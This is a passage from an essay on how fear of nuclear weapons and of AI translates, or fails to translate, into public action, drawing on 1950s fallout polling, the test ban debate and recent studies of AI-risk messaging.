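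The AI statements differ in what they gave readers to do. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave them nothing to do. The October 2025 call for a prohibition invited anyone to sign, an easy step, though signatures alone could not stop a company. "Pacing the Frontier" addressed one government. Jacob Coxon's resignation set an example that only people working in AI could follow.

Fiske's review shows how people can hold a frightening belief for decades without acting on it. By 1983 about 70 per cent of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Respondents to a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average. Yet most people said they seldom worried about it, and most did not write letters, sign petitions or join organizations. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who has a one-third chance of dying, believes she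 can do nothing to change it, and goes on with her normal life.

Fiske found no evidence that people expected their own actions to make a difference, which agrees with Tannenbaum's result. But she points out that most people do very little about politics of any kind, so helplessness may not be the main reason they don't act. They may have been thinking about other things. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed 6,500 Americans in the summer after the Bravo test, and The Harvard Crimson reported that only 8 per cent were "worried most" about war and other world problems.

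Alarm also fades. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes several cycles in which Americans campaigned against nuclear weapons and then lost interest. One quiet period lasted from 1963, the year of the test ban treaty, until the late 1970s.

### Did fear of fallout win the test ban?

Historians such as Lawrence Wittner give public fear of fallout much of the credit for the treaty. Graham accepts that this fear started the public debate but thinks it did little to shape mass opinion. In April 1957, 52 per cent of Americans saw a real danger in fallout from the tests, but support for testing stayed high. In polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or for supporting a ban. A majority wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union throughout those years, as it had in March 1955.

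Graham concludes that campaigners chose the wrong argument. They talked about radiation and pressed the United States to stop testing first, which most people opposed, instead of appealing to the existing support for a joint agreement. He says President Kennedy learned how strong that support was only after deciding to settle for a limited treaty.

Graham is persuasive about the missed opportunity but probably too dismissive of fear. People are not always good at explaining why they hold an opinion. The 10 or 20 per cent who did name fallout were also many millions of adults, enough to sustain a movement and send many letters to the White House. Graham himself credits public pressure with several smaller decisions, including official studies of fallout.

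Supporters of a slowdown in AI are in a similar position. If most people already want safety to come first, frightening them further may achieve less than showing them that an agreement among rivals could work. Polls on AI would be more useful if pollsters asked, as the interviewers did in 1955, both about stopping alone and about stopping along with rivals.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Some critics argue that warnings about AI causing human extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present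 problems such as bias and misinformation, or as a benefit, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems, which worried them more throughout. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Emma Hoes announced the result as a preference for current threats over "sci-fi doom". The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase, but correctly points out that any bias it reveals would have made her less likely to reach a conclusion that defends the warnings. The experiments do not settle whether extinction warnings compete with other issues for newspaper space or parliamentary time, where attention is scarcer than in a questionnaire.

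In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) focus more on whether extinction warnings get people to act than on whether they do harm. They think the warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and can't see themselves in the story. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

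They work for advocacy and communications groups and have a practical interest in the answer, which is no reason to dismiss it. But a message that raises concern about jobs may create pressure for retraining schemes and none for action on superintelligence. Russell had handled the third obstacle differently in the manifesto. He kept the warning of extinction and told readers that they and the people they loved might die in agony.

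Neither of these studies compared a famous speaker with an unknown one, so they don't show whether Hinton's name makes a warning about AI more persuasive, or whether a Nobel laureate would persuade people better than a nurse who had lost her job.

### From the laboratory to 1955

Even a perfect experiment would leave the historical question open. Volunteers in a study read the whole message because they are asked to, and usually answer questions about it within minutes. In July 1955 most people saw a headline at best, and over the following months they also heard from ministers, generals and neighbours who disagreed. An effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a questionnaire therefore cannot show how many minds the manifesto changed in Britain, much less whether it helped bring about a treaty eight years later.

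Averages can also hide effects on the people who mattered most. Einstein's name helped persuade Max Born to sign before the manifesto was published. Eaton, who praised the "brilliant statement", may have been responding to the text as much as to the names. If both men had been among 1,500 Americans polled, they would have moved the result by about a tenth of one per cent.
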